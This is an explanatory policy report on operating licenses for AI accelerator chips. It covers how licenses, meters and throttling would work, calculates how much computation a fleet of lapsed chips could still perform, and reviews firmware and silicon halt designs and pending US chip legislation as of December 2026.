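# What an AI chip should still do after its operating license lapses

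## What an operating license is and what happens when it lapses

An operating license for an AI chip is a signed digital message that lets one particular chip run for a set time or a set amount of work. The chip checks the signature, then counts the time or work used. If it reaches the limit before a valid new license arrives, the license lapses. The chip then enters its lapsed mode, in which it can do only what its designers chose to leave available. That might be nothing, the same work much more slowly, or only some kinds of work. An operating license is different from an export license, which is a government's permission to ship a chip abroad, and from a software license, which is permission to use a program.

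No data-center AI chip appears to be on sale with such a license today. Researchers in AI governance proposed the idea because chips are hard to copy. Data and algorithms spread easily, but a chip is a physical object, and a few companies, mostly in the United States and allied countries, dominate the supply of advanced ones (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, 2025). The researchers think a license could limit what a thief or smuggler gains from a diverted chip, and could let a government control large AI projects more generally if the risks ever seemed to warrant that.

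### The chip and its work

An AI accelerator is a processor specialized for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's H100, a common reference point, has about 80 billion transistors. Most of an accelerator's work is multiplying large grids of numbers, which thousands of arithmetic units do in parallel. These units read the numbers from fast memory mounted beside the processor. The interconnect carries data between chips, over very fast links inside a server or rack (Nvidia's are called NVLink) and over a slower network across the data center.

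A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses FLOP for the total computation in a job and FLOPS for the number of operations the hardware performs per second. A cluster running continuously at 10^20 FLOPS would need 100,000 seconds, or just under 28 hours, to perform 10^25 FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk.

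Real clusters take longer because arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a simple measure, arithmetic intensity, which is arithmetic operations per second divided by memory operations per second. It helps show whether arithmetic or memory is limiting a system. The dependence on data also gives a license designer several places to intervene, because even fast arithmetic units idle when data doesn't reach them.

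A neural network is mostly a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, chips repeatedly run examples through the network, measure the error, calculate how each weight should change to reduce it, and update the weights. When thousands of chips train one model together, they usually exchange results at every step, so training depends heavily on the interconnect, the links between chips. Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, without changing its weights. It uses the same arithmetic units and memory as training. Large models often need several linked chips for inference too, so O'Gara and colleagues list interconnect traffic as a sign of both distributed training and distributed inference. A chip therefore can't distinguish the two from heavy interconnect traffic alone.

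Most of these proposals mainly target frontier training, which means training a general-purpose model at or near the largest scale of the day. O'Gara and colleagues gave more than 100,000 H100s as an example of the hardware used to train such a model in 2025.

### License, meter and throttling action

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes an early and fairly complete version of the idea. Every high-performance data-center AI chip would have a hardened security module. The module would check that the chip's firmware and software are valid and up to date and, where a license applies, that the license is current. If any check failed, the module would block the chip from operating, so outdated firmware could stop a chip even if its license had not lapsed. The manufacturer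 or a regulator would renew the license key periodically, but would withhold it if, for example, the owner had acquired the chip in breach of an export agreement or the user refused to take part in a legally required verification process.

In a 2024 report, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, divided such a system into three parts, and O'Gara and colleagues use the same division. The license states how much the chip may do. The meter, a counter on the chip, tracks use against the license. The throttling action removes or reduces one of the chip's capabilities when no valid license is present.

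A meter could count elapsed time or energy, though these are the crudest measures. A more selective meter might count uses of the floating-point units, bytes moved to and from memory, or bytes sent over the interconnect, each of which tracks a somewhat different kind of work. The engineer James Petrie, whose designs O'Gara and colleagues draw on, prefers clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's work, because they are easy to count, relatively hard to tamper with, and a fair proxy for the operations used in training. Counting several quantities at once would make a false reading harder to keep up.

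Throttling could disable or limit one of the chip's capabilities, such as memory transfers, or all of them at once. Ordinary computers already have an extreme form called Secure Boot, which prevents a machin​e from starting if its firmware lacks an authentic signature.

Suppose an operator requests a license for a chip with the device number 4417 (the numbers here are invented). The chip's maker has fixed that number in the hardware, along with the license provider's public key, a code that can confirm the provider's signature but cannot produce one. The provider writes a short message that names device 4417, bears the license number 12 and allows 10^15 clock cycles, then signs it with a private key that it never shares. The operator loads the message onto the chip. This needs no live connection to the provider, and O'Gara and colleagues call the whole scheme "offline licensing".

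The chip now makes three checks. The signature has to match the public key, or anyone could write licenses. The device number has to be the chip's own, or one license could serve a whole warehouse of chips. And the license number has to be new, or the operator could reload the same license forever. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the chip reject any number lower than the last one it used. Taken literally, that rule would still let the operator reload the last license, so the chip has to reject an equal number as well. It also has to remember the last number and the remaining allowance while the power is off. Otherwise, switching it off and on again might erase the record and make an old license look new.

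The checks pass and the meter starts. At 1.5 billion cycles per second, 10^15 cycles last about 7.7 days. A careful operator requests license number 13 well before then, and if it arrives in time, users notice nothing. It may not arrive, because the provider refused it, a server failed, or a file was misplaced. In that case, the allowance reaches zero on the eighth day, probably in the middle of a job, the throttling action takes effect, and the chip enters its lapsed mode. If number 13 arrives three days later, the chip makes the same three checks and returns to full capacity.

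### Two kinds of expiry

License number 12 ran out because the chip had used up an allowance. A license can also expire on a set date. CNAS's periodically renewed key appears to work this way, while O'Gara and colleagues describe a license for a specified amount of computation, such as a number of operations or memory transfers. The choice matters when specifying a lapsed mode because it determines when lapses happen and what they interrupt.

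Expiry by date needs a clock that the operator cannot set back, even while the chip is unpowered, but it gives the regulator a fixed deadline. A license that expires on 30 June, for example, is invalid after that date however much the chip has been used, and all chips with the same date lapse together.

A license that expires after a set amount of work needs only a counter that keeps its value when the power is off. It limits how much more the chip can compute, but not when, so an operator who expects to lose access can leave licensed chips switched off and use the allowance a year later. Because the counter advances only while the chip is working, the license tends to lapse in the middle of a job. A limit on clock cycles falls between a time limit and a work limit. If the counted clock keeps running while the chip waits for data, an idle chip also uses up its license, so the designer has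 to specify which clock to count. A license can also have both a time limit and a work limit, and expire at whichever comes first.

Designers must also choose how large an allowance each license grants. With a small allowance, the license lapses soon after the provider stops renewing it, but the operator must renew more often, and each renewal is another chance for an accidental lapse.

A lapse of either kind is reversible, unlike destroying the chip. O'Gara and colleagues mention destructive responses, including deactivating the hardware and deleting data, but as a defense against physical tampering. Unlike tampering, a lapse can happen to an operator who has done nothing wrong. If chips destroyed themselves whenever a renewal came late, an operator could lose expensive equipment to a clerical error. A lapse also works without anyone reaching the chip, unlike a remote kill switch as people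 usually imagine one, where somebody sends a command to turn the chip off. The provider just stops sending licenses. This works even on a smuggled chip whose new owner keeps it off every network, though only after the current license has run out.

### What the proposals would have a lapsed chip do

The proposals differ on what should happen after a license lapses. CNAS's security module blocks the chip. O'Gara and colleagues leave the choice open, writing that the chip "would shut down or operate only at a reduced capacity". A blocked chip can't contribute to a training run or run a hospital's software, while 100,000 slowed chips still provide some combined computing power, depending on how much each is slowed. "Reduced capacity" could also mean a chip that keeps its full arithmetic speed but has slow links to its neighbors, or one that keeps fast links only within a small group of chips,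 called a pod.

Intel On Demand, which O'Gara and colleagues cite as a licensing system already in use, is a loose commercial precedent. Customers buy licenses to unlock additional functions on a chip that already works without one. A chip under a governance license would need that license to operate fully.

### Deployment and law in December 2026

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the nearest thing to a survey of readiness, Ansari (2026) graded 20 hardware mechanisms in April on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari put on-chip metering of computation on the third step, "requires R&D", which is for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic, memory accesses, link traffic and power, but its designers meant them for debugging. Because firmware can reach these counters, Ansari considers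 a license system that relied on them the weakest of the available designs against a determined attacker.

CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years of technical work to build its full architecture. Ansari, citing the same authors, adds another four years before enough chips in use would have it. If work began in January 2027 and those estimates held, the first finished designs would appear between mid-2028 and early 2031, and wide coverage would follow between 2032 and 2035. Better design tools may have shortened the first stage since 2024, but they help much less with the second, which depends on how fast owners replace their chips. CNAS also described a quicker but weaker option, in which a firmware update would put an early form of operating license on chips bound for countries with a high risk of smuggling.

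Chip companies are adopting tracking for now. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it will require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes the aim as helping to combat smuggling and diversion, and *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tool as a way for these companies to prove where their chips are. Knowing a chip's location helps a license provider decide whether to renew. The software is not a license, though, and neither article describes it as a condition for the chip to compute.

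Congress is heading the same way, and is considering several chip measures for the fiscal year 2027 defense authorization bill. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for them for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach three bills to the package. None of the three is law yet.

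The Chip Security Act comes closest to the subject of operating licenses. As Faisal describes the bill, it would require the Commerce Department to make companies track where their exported AI chips are or monitor inventories of them. Companies could comply, for example, by timing a signal to and from the chip, which locates it to within about 50 miles, or through on-site audits. The Act does not require a chip found in the wrong country to stop working. *The Chip Security Act*, an undated defense of the bill by an advocacy group, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes a clause saying that the Act may not be read as requiring a mechanism that could "hinder the capability or functionality" of a covered chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing here means disabling a chip outside an approved area). The Action Fund says that the Act therefore prohibits kill switches,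 but the quoted words say only that the Act does not require them. On their own, those words would not stop a manufacturer from adding an operating license voluntarily, or a later law from requiring one. But throttling a chip plainly hinders its functionality, so under this wording the Act could not be used to mandate throttling. The final text of the defense bill could still change the clause.

The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips in the same class as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Blackwell is a generation newer than the H200, which the US government still allows into China case by case. The act would also give Congress 30 days to block export licenses for other advanced chips. The Match Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department keep Chinese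 companies from renting Nvidia chips in data centers outside China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Faisal reports that the Overwatch Act now also addresses remote access. As these reports describe them, none of the bills would disable or slow a chip that somebody already owns.

In July 2026, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) reported on a separate bill that covers AI models rather than chips. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order the throttling or full shutdown of models that cost $100 million or more to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day. It exempts incidents during red-teaming, the deliberate probing of a model for dangerous behavior. A company could obey an order by switching off one model and giving the same chips other work within the hour, whereas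 a lapsed operating license limits a chip whichever model its owner wants to run.

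## Deciding what a lapse must stop and what it must leave running

A lapse affects everything on the chip at once, so whoever specifies the lapsed mode has to decide beforehand which work is worth stopping. That depends on why the license ran out, which the chip cannot detect. The lapse is identical whether the chip was smuggled, its owner turned an inspector away, it belongs to a hospital whose form was lost by a clerk at the license provider, or it is one of many that lapsed together because a country's government decided to stop large training runs.

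### Four reasons for a missing license

Theft and smuggling are the easiest case. A thief can profit from any work the chip does, including running somebody else's model for paying customers, so a lapse should stop all useful computation, even when only a few chips are involved. The chip should keep only the functions it needs to accept a new license, in case the rightful owner gets it back. Leaving the chip useful does more harm than disabling it, since disabling it hurts hardly anyone with a legitimate claim. The exception is someone who bought the chip in good faith, and that buyer can apply for a license.

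The smuggling trade is large. *Data Insights*, from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI hardware and training runs, reported in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. If each chip and its share of the server cost $30,000 to $40,000, that would be 75,000 to 100,000 chips, presumably spread among many buyers. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, cites a much higher estimate of over a million Nvidia chips reaching China through gray markets since October 2022, but those chips were deliberately downgraded.

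When an owner refuses a required check, the lapse should stop the work the check was about. If an inspector wanted to know the size of a training run, large training should stop, while services that other people depend on should continue at least until those people can move elsewhere. If the check concerned location, the chip may have been diverted, and the case for stopping everything is stronger. For the disputed work, too much leniency is the worse error, because an owner who can still do most of what they want on lapsed chips will be better off refusing than complying. With ordinary services, being too strict is worse. The owner usually has customers, whom a hard stop would punish, and is at a known address, so fines or a court order can reach them anyway.

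A chip can fail a location check even if its owner is complying. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that when a signal-timing check can't rule out a forbidden location, a regulator could assume the worst. The regulator would then treat a delay caused by network congestion as evasion. They also ask how such checks could work in a data center that keeps its machines off the internet for security, a practice regulators would normally want to encourage. A single failed check seems too little to justify withholding a license.

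An honest owner whose renewal failed should ideally lose nothing. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the largest known AI data center, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, at $35 billion. Over an assumed life of five years, that is about $19 million for each day the equipment stands idle, before counting lost sales or the harm to people who relied on it. Failed renewals would also be routine. If a training job uses 100,000 chips that each renew weekly, and one renewal in 100,000 fails, then on average one chip in the job will lapse every week. When the owner is honest, a needless stop does far more harm than a few days of unlicensed work, and the obvious remedy is a grace period in which the chips keep running at full speed.

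A deliberate halt targets a kind of work, regardless of who is doing it. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs beyond a set amount of computation. Frontier training should stop everywhere, but nearly everything else should continue, because by then hospitals, banks and laboratories will be using the same kinds of chips. People disagree about whether it is worse to miss a training run or to interrupt other work. Al Ramiah and colleagues fear catastrophic and irreversible harm, so they consider a missed run worse than almost any outage. Someone who rates that risk lower will give more weight to the outage, which could be very large because a halt makes millions of chips lapse together.

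Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, since many states will not accept a single authority that can turn off their computers. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, study AI chips with a second, tamper-protected processor that enforces agreed rules. They warn that if one bloc of countries built that processor for another, deliberate flaws in the license mechanism might let the first bloc restrict the second's chips in unexpected ways. If chips keep running ordinary services after a lapse, this power is less useful as a weapon and probably easier for the other side to accept.

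A 2024 memo about the same technology, on the website of deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, lists a narrower requirement that would suit a halt well. Users would need a non-expired license only for computations in a certain size range, so small jobs could keep running after a lapse. But each chip handles only its own share of a job, so the hardware would need a trustworthy way to determine the size of the whole job.

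No single lapsed mode suits every case, because shutting the chip down completely, which is right for a smuggler, would ruin an honest owner. Each license could instead state what the chip may do after the license expires. A provider could write strict terms for chips going where smuggling is common and looser terms for a hospital. A chip stolen from the hospital would keep the looser terms, so the provider has to consider the risk of theft as well as the owner's character. The provider can also send an honest owner a short temporary license, on a memory stick if necessary. People, who can at least investigate, would then judge why a license is missing.

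### A test of hindrance

Stopping a thief's chip completely needs no arithmetic. A partial restriction does, because a great many slow chips can still do a great deal of work. The quantity to calculate is the residual capacity, the total computation that a fleet of lapsed chips can still perform in a given period:

residual capacity = fraction of speed left × number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

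Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform each second if it never had to wait for data. Utilization is the share of that peak the chip achieves in practice.

If 100,000 H100-class chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second, run at full speed with 40% utilization for 180 days (15.6 million seconds), they perform 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 1.56×10^7 operations, or about 6×10^26. If the regulator wants the total to stay under 10^26, the lapsed chips may keep about 16% of their speed. To stay under 10^25, they may keep about 1.6%. With a million chips, both limits fall tenfold, to 1.6% and 0.16%.

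The effect of a fixed percentage therefore depends on how many chips it applies to. Ansari reports that RAND's offline licensing design would let a chip with an expired license fall back to 1% of its performance. That limit is severe for 100,000 chips, but larger fleets would keep more computing power. Epoch AI rates the New Carlisle site at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100), and *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch analysis from June 2026, estimates that chipmakers sold 20.2 million through 2025. The table applies the same assumptions to each of these fleets.

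| Fleet (H100-class chips) | Operations in 180 days at full speed | Operations in 180 days at 1% | Speed that keeps the total under 10^26 | Speed that keeps the total under 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6.2×10^26 | 6.2×10^24 | 16% | 1.6% |
| 700,000 (largest known site) | 4.4×10^27 | 4.4×10^25 | 2.3% | 0.23% |
| 1 million | 6.2×10^27 | 6.2×10^25 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 20.2 million (sales through 2025) | 1.3×10^29 | 1.3×10^27 | 0.08% | 0.008% |

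The last row is an upper bound. No single owner has close to that many chips, and running one job across all of them would be difficult. Still, it shows that 1% is not safe for every fleet. Since a chip can't reliably detect how many other chips are in its fleet, the regulator has to set the percentage based on the largest fleet that one actor, or several acting together, might assemble.

That fleet keeps growing. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, from 100,000 H100-equivalents that September to 300,000 by June 2025. If a manufacturer fixes the percentage in hardware and the trend continues for two years, the largest site at the end of that period will be able to do about eleven times as much in lapsed mode as the largest site at the start.

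The H100's 10^15 is its approximate speed with 16-bit numbers. It is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the permitted percentages halve if an operator can train with those. Utilization may also rise when a chip slows down, because memory and links keep up more easily with slower arithmetic. If utilization is 80% instead of 40%, the permitted percentages halve again.

The formula also shows how much computation a grace period allows. In a week at full speed, 100,000 chips perform 2.4×10^25 operations, slightly more than OpenAI used to train GPT-4 by Epoch AI's estimate. A hospital with 200 chips could perform only 1/500 as much in the same time. A regulator could reasonably give small owners a long grace period and the largest ones a day or two, with staff on call to fix a failed renewal.

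The test can give the wrong answer for stolen chips. A thousand stolen chips running at full speed for 180 days perform about 6×10^24 operations, which is below both limits, so a regulator who relied on the formula alone would leave them running. Stolen chips should be stopped however few there are, to make theft pointless.

### The two limits and the largest training runs

Both limits come from government rules, and neither was originally a ban. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, but may still train the model. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the European Commission can change this threshold by a delegated act, without a full vote of Parliament. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically.

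U.S. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered clusters with fast networking and a peak above 10^20 operations per second, which is about the peak of 100,000 H100-class chips. A new order revoked it in January 2025, which ended the federal reporting duty but did not affect any thresholds in state law.

Training runs now far exceed 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2.1×10^25 operations to train, and by about mid-2025 it had listed 33 models at or above 10^25. It identifies xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10^26, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

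Epoch AI's overview lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at approximately 5×10^26 calculations. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra seems to have passed it, at nearly 10^27, according to an October *New York Times* figure quoted in Parekh's *AI Loops 101* (2026). These are estimates, and some are rough. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI often infers the computation from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose true figure it knows, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

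Even with errors of that size, the comparison is useful. A lapsed fleet limited to 10^26 operations in 180 days could repeat GPT-4's training almost five times, but it could complete only a fifth of the computation used to train Grok 4 and about a tenth of that used for GPT-6 Astra. A limit of 10^26 is low enough for a regulator that wants to hinder frontier training as it stands in December 2026. The stricter limit of 10^25 makes sense if the regulator wants to prevent even a model on GPT-4's scale, since it allows just under half of that training run.

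One large site shows how much the percentage matters. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data center could perform 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. At 1% of its speed, the site would need a little over four months for one. That would seriously hinder training a 2026 frontier model, but it would be a much smaller obstacle to training a model at 2023 scale.

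### What the formula leaves out

Slowing lapsed chips only delays a large training run, because the operator can keep running them past the 180 days assumed here. At full speed, the fleet of 100,000 would need about 145 days to match Grok 4's computation. It would need two and a half years at 16% of full speed, and about 25 years at 1.6%. Epoch AI estimates that training computation for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, frontier models would use some fifty times as much training computation by the time the fleet running at 16% finished as they did when it started.

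If a halt is meant to buy time, that delay is most of the benefit. But a speed limit doesn't cap total computation, and developers have been willing to wait longer for training to finish. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer runs. A regulator who expects a lapse to last two years and wants to keep the total under 10^25 operations would have to lower the speed limit from 1.6% to 0.4%.

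**Energy.** A slowed chip still draws power while it waits. New Carlisle's 1.1 gigawatts come to about 1,600 watts per H100-equivalent, including cooling and other overhead. Suppose a lapsed chip at 1.6% of its speed still needs a fifth of that. Each operation then uses over twelve times as much energy as before, but the total electricity bill is lower than at full speed because the chips draw less power. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, 100,000 such chips would use under $10 million of electricity in 180 days. A company might well find a better use for the money and the building, but the cost would hardly deter a government that badly wanted the model.

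As algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model. If the computation needed for a given result halved every year, then in two years 10^26 operations would achieve what takes 4×10^26 today, which is close to what was used to train Grok 4. So a limit can fall further behind the frontier every year and still permit more dangerous models than it did when the regulator set it. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts regularly revise thresholds and calibrate them with tests of what models can do. That works only if the chip can accept a new limit after its license lapses, which isn't possible if the limit is a percentage wired into the silicon.

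The comparison with Grok 4 assumes that the operator trains a model from scratch, but many will start with an existing one. An operator who downloads a capable model and gives it another 10^24 operations of training (an invented figure) would finish in 18 days on 100,000 chips running at 1.6% of their normal speed. Ansari lists fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a model for a purpose, among the loopholes in compute thresholds. Others include distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, and enlarging a model after training it below the threshold. Developers can also move computation from training to inference by letting a model work longer on each answer.

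Total training computation is an imperfect measure of capability, even at the leading companies. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI used less computation for GPT-5's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, than for its predecessor's. A lapsed mode that passes the test hinders training new models at the largest scale. To stop someone from adapting an existing dangerous model, the lapse would have to leave very little running.

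An owner whose chips lapse in one building may own or rent licensed chips in another. The owner can then give the lapsed chips any work they can still do, such as serving customers, and free the licensed chips for training. Training may continue almost undisturbed even if the lapsed chips have very little capacity left, so a provider acting against one owner has to consider all the chips that owner can reach.

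Geography matters for the same reason. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. An American halt could in principle reach most of it, but the chips now in use have no operating licenses. These chips may soon matter less, since Bogaart and colleagues also find that new capacity is doubling every nine months. If that continued and every new chip needed a license, chips without one would make up about a quarter of the total 18 months after the first licensed chips shipped. By today's count, those unlicensed chips would still amount to more than 20 million H100-equivalents running at full speed.

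## Stopping all computation

If a chip halts completely, the fraction of speed left in the residual-capacity formula is zero, so a regulator no longer has to guess how large a fleet might grow. James Petrie has published two designs for a full halt. The earlier design puts the license check in firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, and could in principle be installed on chips that owners already have. The later design builds thousands of copies of the check into the silicon. It would be much harder to defeat, but it requires a new generation of chips.

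### A halt in firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, looked for the simplest version that a manufacturer could deploy within a year. When the chip powers on, Secure Boot confirms that the manufacturer signed the firmware. A counter that only moves upward keeps the owner from reinstalling older firmware that lacks the license check. The firmware then searches the chip's permanent memory for an unused license. It checks the license's signature and the two numbers, and that the allowance is a sensible figure, such as not being negative.

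If a license passes, the firmware records its number as used and only then adds the allowance to the meter. If the power fails between the two steps, the owner loses a license, whereas the reverse order might let the owner use one twice. The meter counts down clock cycles while the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and searches for another license. Petrie recommends storing several, so that an approved owner's work isn't interrupted needlessly. If the chip finds none, it sends an error message requesting more and performs no computation until one arrives.

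This minimal design doesn't save the meter reading when the power goes off, so the owner loses the rest of the current license. If a license covers 10^15 cycles, or about 7.7 days, a power cut on the first day wastes most of a week's allowance. The chip may also be able to accept only a limited number of licenses. Petrie suggests recording each one in one-way fuses to prevent reuse, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. Five years of continuous work would take about 240 such licenses. With 100 fuses, at one fuse per license, each license would have to last at least 18 days, and every unplanned restart would use up another fuse. A chip with fewer fuses therefore needs longer licenses, so the regulator has to wait longer for one to lapse.

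Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. Public documentation suggested that the H100 already had the necessary security features, but did not include how much protected memory it had free. The weakness is that the whole halt depends on one piece of firmware and the hardware guarding it. As Rohlf (2024) argued in a critique of the CNAS and RAND proposals, attackers need little effort to exploit a software flaw that works on every chip, whereas an attack that must be customized for each chip takes more work with every chip.

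### A halt built into the silicon

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, through the chip's ordinary logic to avoid relying on one weak point. Each block performs a simple operation that the chip needs, such as adding two numbers or sending a packet of data left or right.

A block's allowance is zero when the power comes on, so it can do nothing useful until it receives a license. It generates a large random number, which the chip sends to the license provider, probably through the owner. The provider signs a license valid only for that number. The block checks the signature using a public key wired into its circuit and, if the signature is valid, raises its allowance. Each operation then lowers the allowance by one, and the block stops performing operations when it reaches zero. Because each request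 contains a new random number, old licenses cannot be reused.

The circuit that checks signatures contains most of a block's transistors. It needs roughly 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie rounds the total for the whole block up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

An attacker who disables a block also loses the operation it performs. To use the chip, the attacker would have to bypass thousands of blocks without damaging the logic around them. Petrie would also vary the signature methods, so that a flaw in one would not unlock the whole chip. Ansari cautions that the blocks lie exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. He puts off-switches of this kind on the same "requires R&D" step as metering.

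After a power cut, a chip with Petrie's firmware can restart from a stored license, but a security block can't store one in advance because the license has to match a number the block has just generated. If a storm cuts both the power and the network, a data center full of chips with security blocks stays halted after the power returns, until somebody exchanges messages with the provider. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, plus backup channels such as satellite links or storage devices carried by hand. Longer licenses help only if the power stays on, since losing power resets every allowance to zero.

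The provider also has to sign far more licenses if each block needs its own than if each chip does. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licenses per block per day. The provider would then sign two billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second. Weekly licenses for a million whole chips would require about 140,000 signatures a day.

### Refusing to boot and halting during operation

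Secure Boot checks once, when the machine starts. A license check that worked the same way wouldn't interrupt a job or lose data in memory, because no job would be running yet. But an operator could easily avoid the check by leaving the chip on after its license expired.

Halting during operation closes that gap, but the chip has to compare the meter with the allowance frequently. Petrie warns that an attacker might find ways to use the chip without triggering the comparison, and recommends tying it to frequent operations that are hard to disable. The security blocks make this tie closest, because the same circuit does the counting and the work. Both designs also check at power-on, but neither refuses to boot, since a chip whose firmware never started could not request a license.

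Unlike a refusal at startup, a halt in mid-operation can make a computation faulty. Each security block counts down its own operations, so the busiest blocks reach zero first and part of the chip stops while the rest keeps running. Petrie notes that if any part of a chip is broken, the overall computation is faulty, and Ansari describes the blocks as introducing faults. The owner loses time if the fault stops the chip, but if the chip keeps running with wrong numbers, it could corrupt a model for hours before anyone noticed, or send a hospital a wrong result.

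A specification should therefore require the whole chip to stop cleanly when the first block is about to run out. The warning signal does not need protection from the owner, because blocking it would only spoil the owner's own results. Whether the chip also gets time to save its work is a separate choice.

### What a halted chip must keep running

A chip that stops every function can't be restarted with a license, and its owner can't tell it from a broken one. A few functions must therefore keep working after the halt. A tester can check each of them by giving a chip a tiny allowance and letting it run out.

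| Function | What goes wrong without it | How an operator or tester would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting and checking licenses | The halt becomes permanent | A valid license has no effect |
| Error reporting | Staff mistake a lapse for a hardware failure and may replace a working chip | The server reports a timeout or a missing device, with no reason |
| Memory refresh | The job's unsaved data disappears, even if a license arrives a minute later | A known pattern written before the halt comes back damaged after renewal |
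| Read-out path | The data survives, but the owner can't reach it without a new license | An attempt to copy the pattern out during the halt fails |

Besides checking signatures, the chip in Petrie's silicon design has to collect random numbers from every block, send them out, and deliver each license to the right block. A small processor on the chip could handle these messages. It needs little protection, because each block checks everything it receives from outside, but none of its work may depend on logic that the blocks control. If license messages passed through a data switch that halts without a license, the chip would need a license to receive one. Testers might miss this flaw if they always renewed the license before the allowance reached zero, so the test should begin with the power off and no license loaded.

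Under the CNAS proposal, outdated firmware blocks the chip too, so a halted chip must also be able to accept a firmware update. Otherwise the owner could not install the version that would unblock it.

The error report should include the reason for the failure, such as "no license stored", "wrong device number" or "signature invalid", because different people would need to fix each problem. If it contained only a failure code, all three problems would go to the hardware team. Including the number of the last license would help the provider find a lost renewal.

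An AI chip's main memory holds each bit as a tiny electric charge that leaks away, so the memory's control circuits have to refresh it many times a second. They need power and a running clock throughout the halt. A read-out path lets the owner copy the data to the server without computing on it. At 50 gigabytes a second, copying everything from an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory would take less than two seconds. Only someone who could read the memory before the lapse should be able to use this path. Otherwise, people could use a halt to copy somebody else's model.

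Memory refresh and read-out are mainly for honest owners. A stolen chip has usually lost its memory contents by the time the thief plugs it in again, so a regulator concerned only with theft could leave out both functions. Each function that stays on also gives an attacker something else to probe.

### The case for a halt

Stopping all computation doesn't require identifying what kind of work the chip is doing. Petrie thought the firmware changes would probably be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some of its chips in 2021, because those had to distinguish mining from other work. A halt also stops work that a limit on training computation can miss, including fine-tuning, distillation and a thief's paid inference service.

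Stopping all computation leaves almost no computing capacity, however large the fleet. The small processor that handles licenses can still do a little arithmetic, but nothing useful for training. As data centers grow or algorithms improve, regulators don't have to revise the percentage of capacity that unlicensed chips may keep.

A complete stop is also simpler to test than any partial restriction. The tester runs a short program on each kind of arithmetic unit in each number format, and the chip fails if any calculation finishes. If the chip uses security blocks, someone also has to inspect its layout for routes around them. Testing a chip that should run at 1% of its normal speed is harder because the tester has to find the program that runs fastest under the restriction, and a better programmer may later find a faster one.

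Chips with stored licenses can keep running after the provider stops issuing new ones. Suppose each of 100,000 H100-class chips holds four licenses of 10^15 cycles at that point. The fleet can then run at full speed for another month and perform about 10^26 operations, five times as many as GPT-4's training took. To limit stockpiling, Petrie suggests that regulators ask for signed evidence from the chip that it has used its old licenses before they issue more. Spare licenses also protect an honest owner from a failed renewal, so a provider has to weigh that protection against the delay to a deliberate halt when it decides how many days' worth to allow.

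### The case against it

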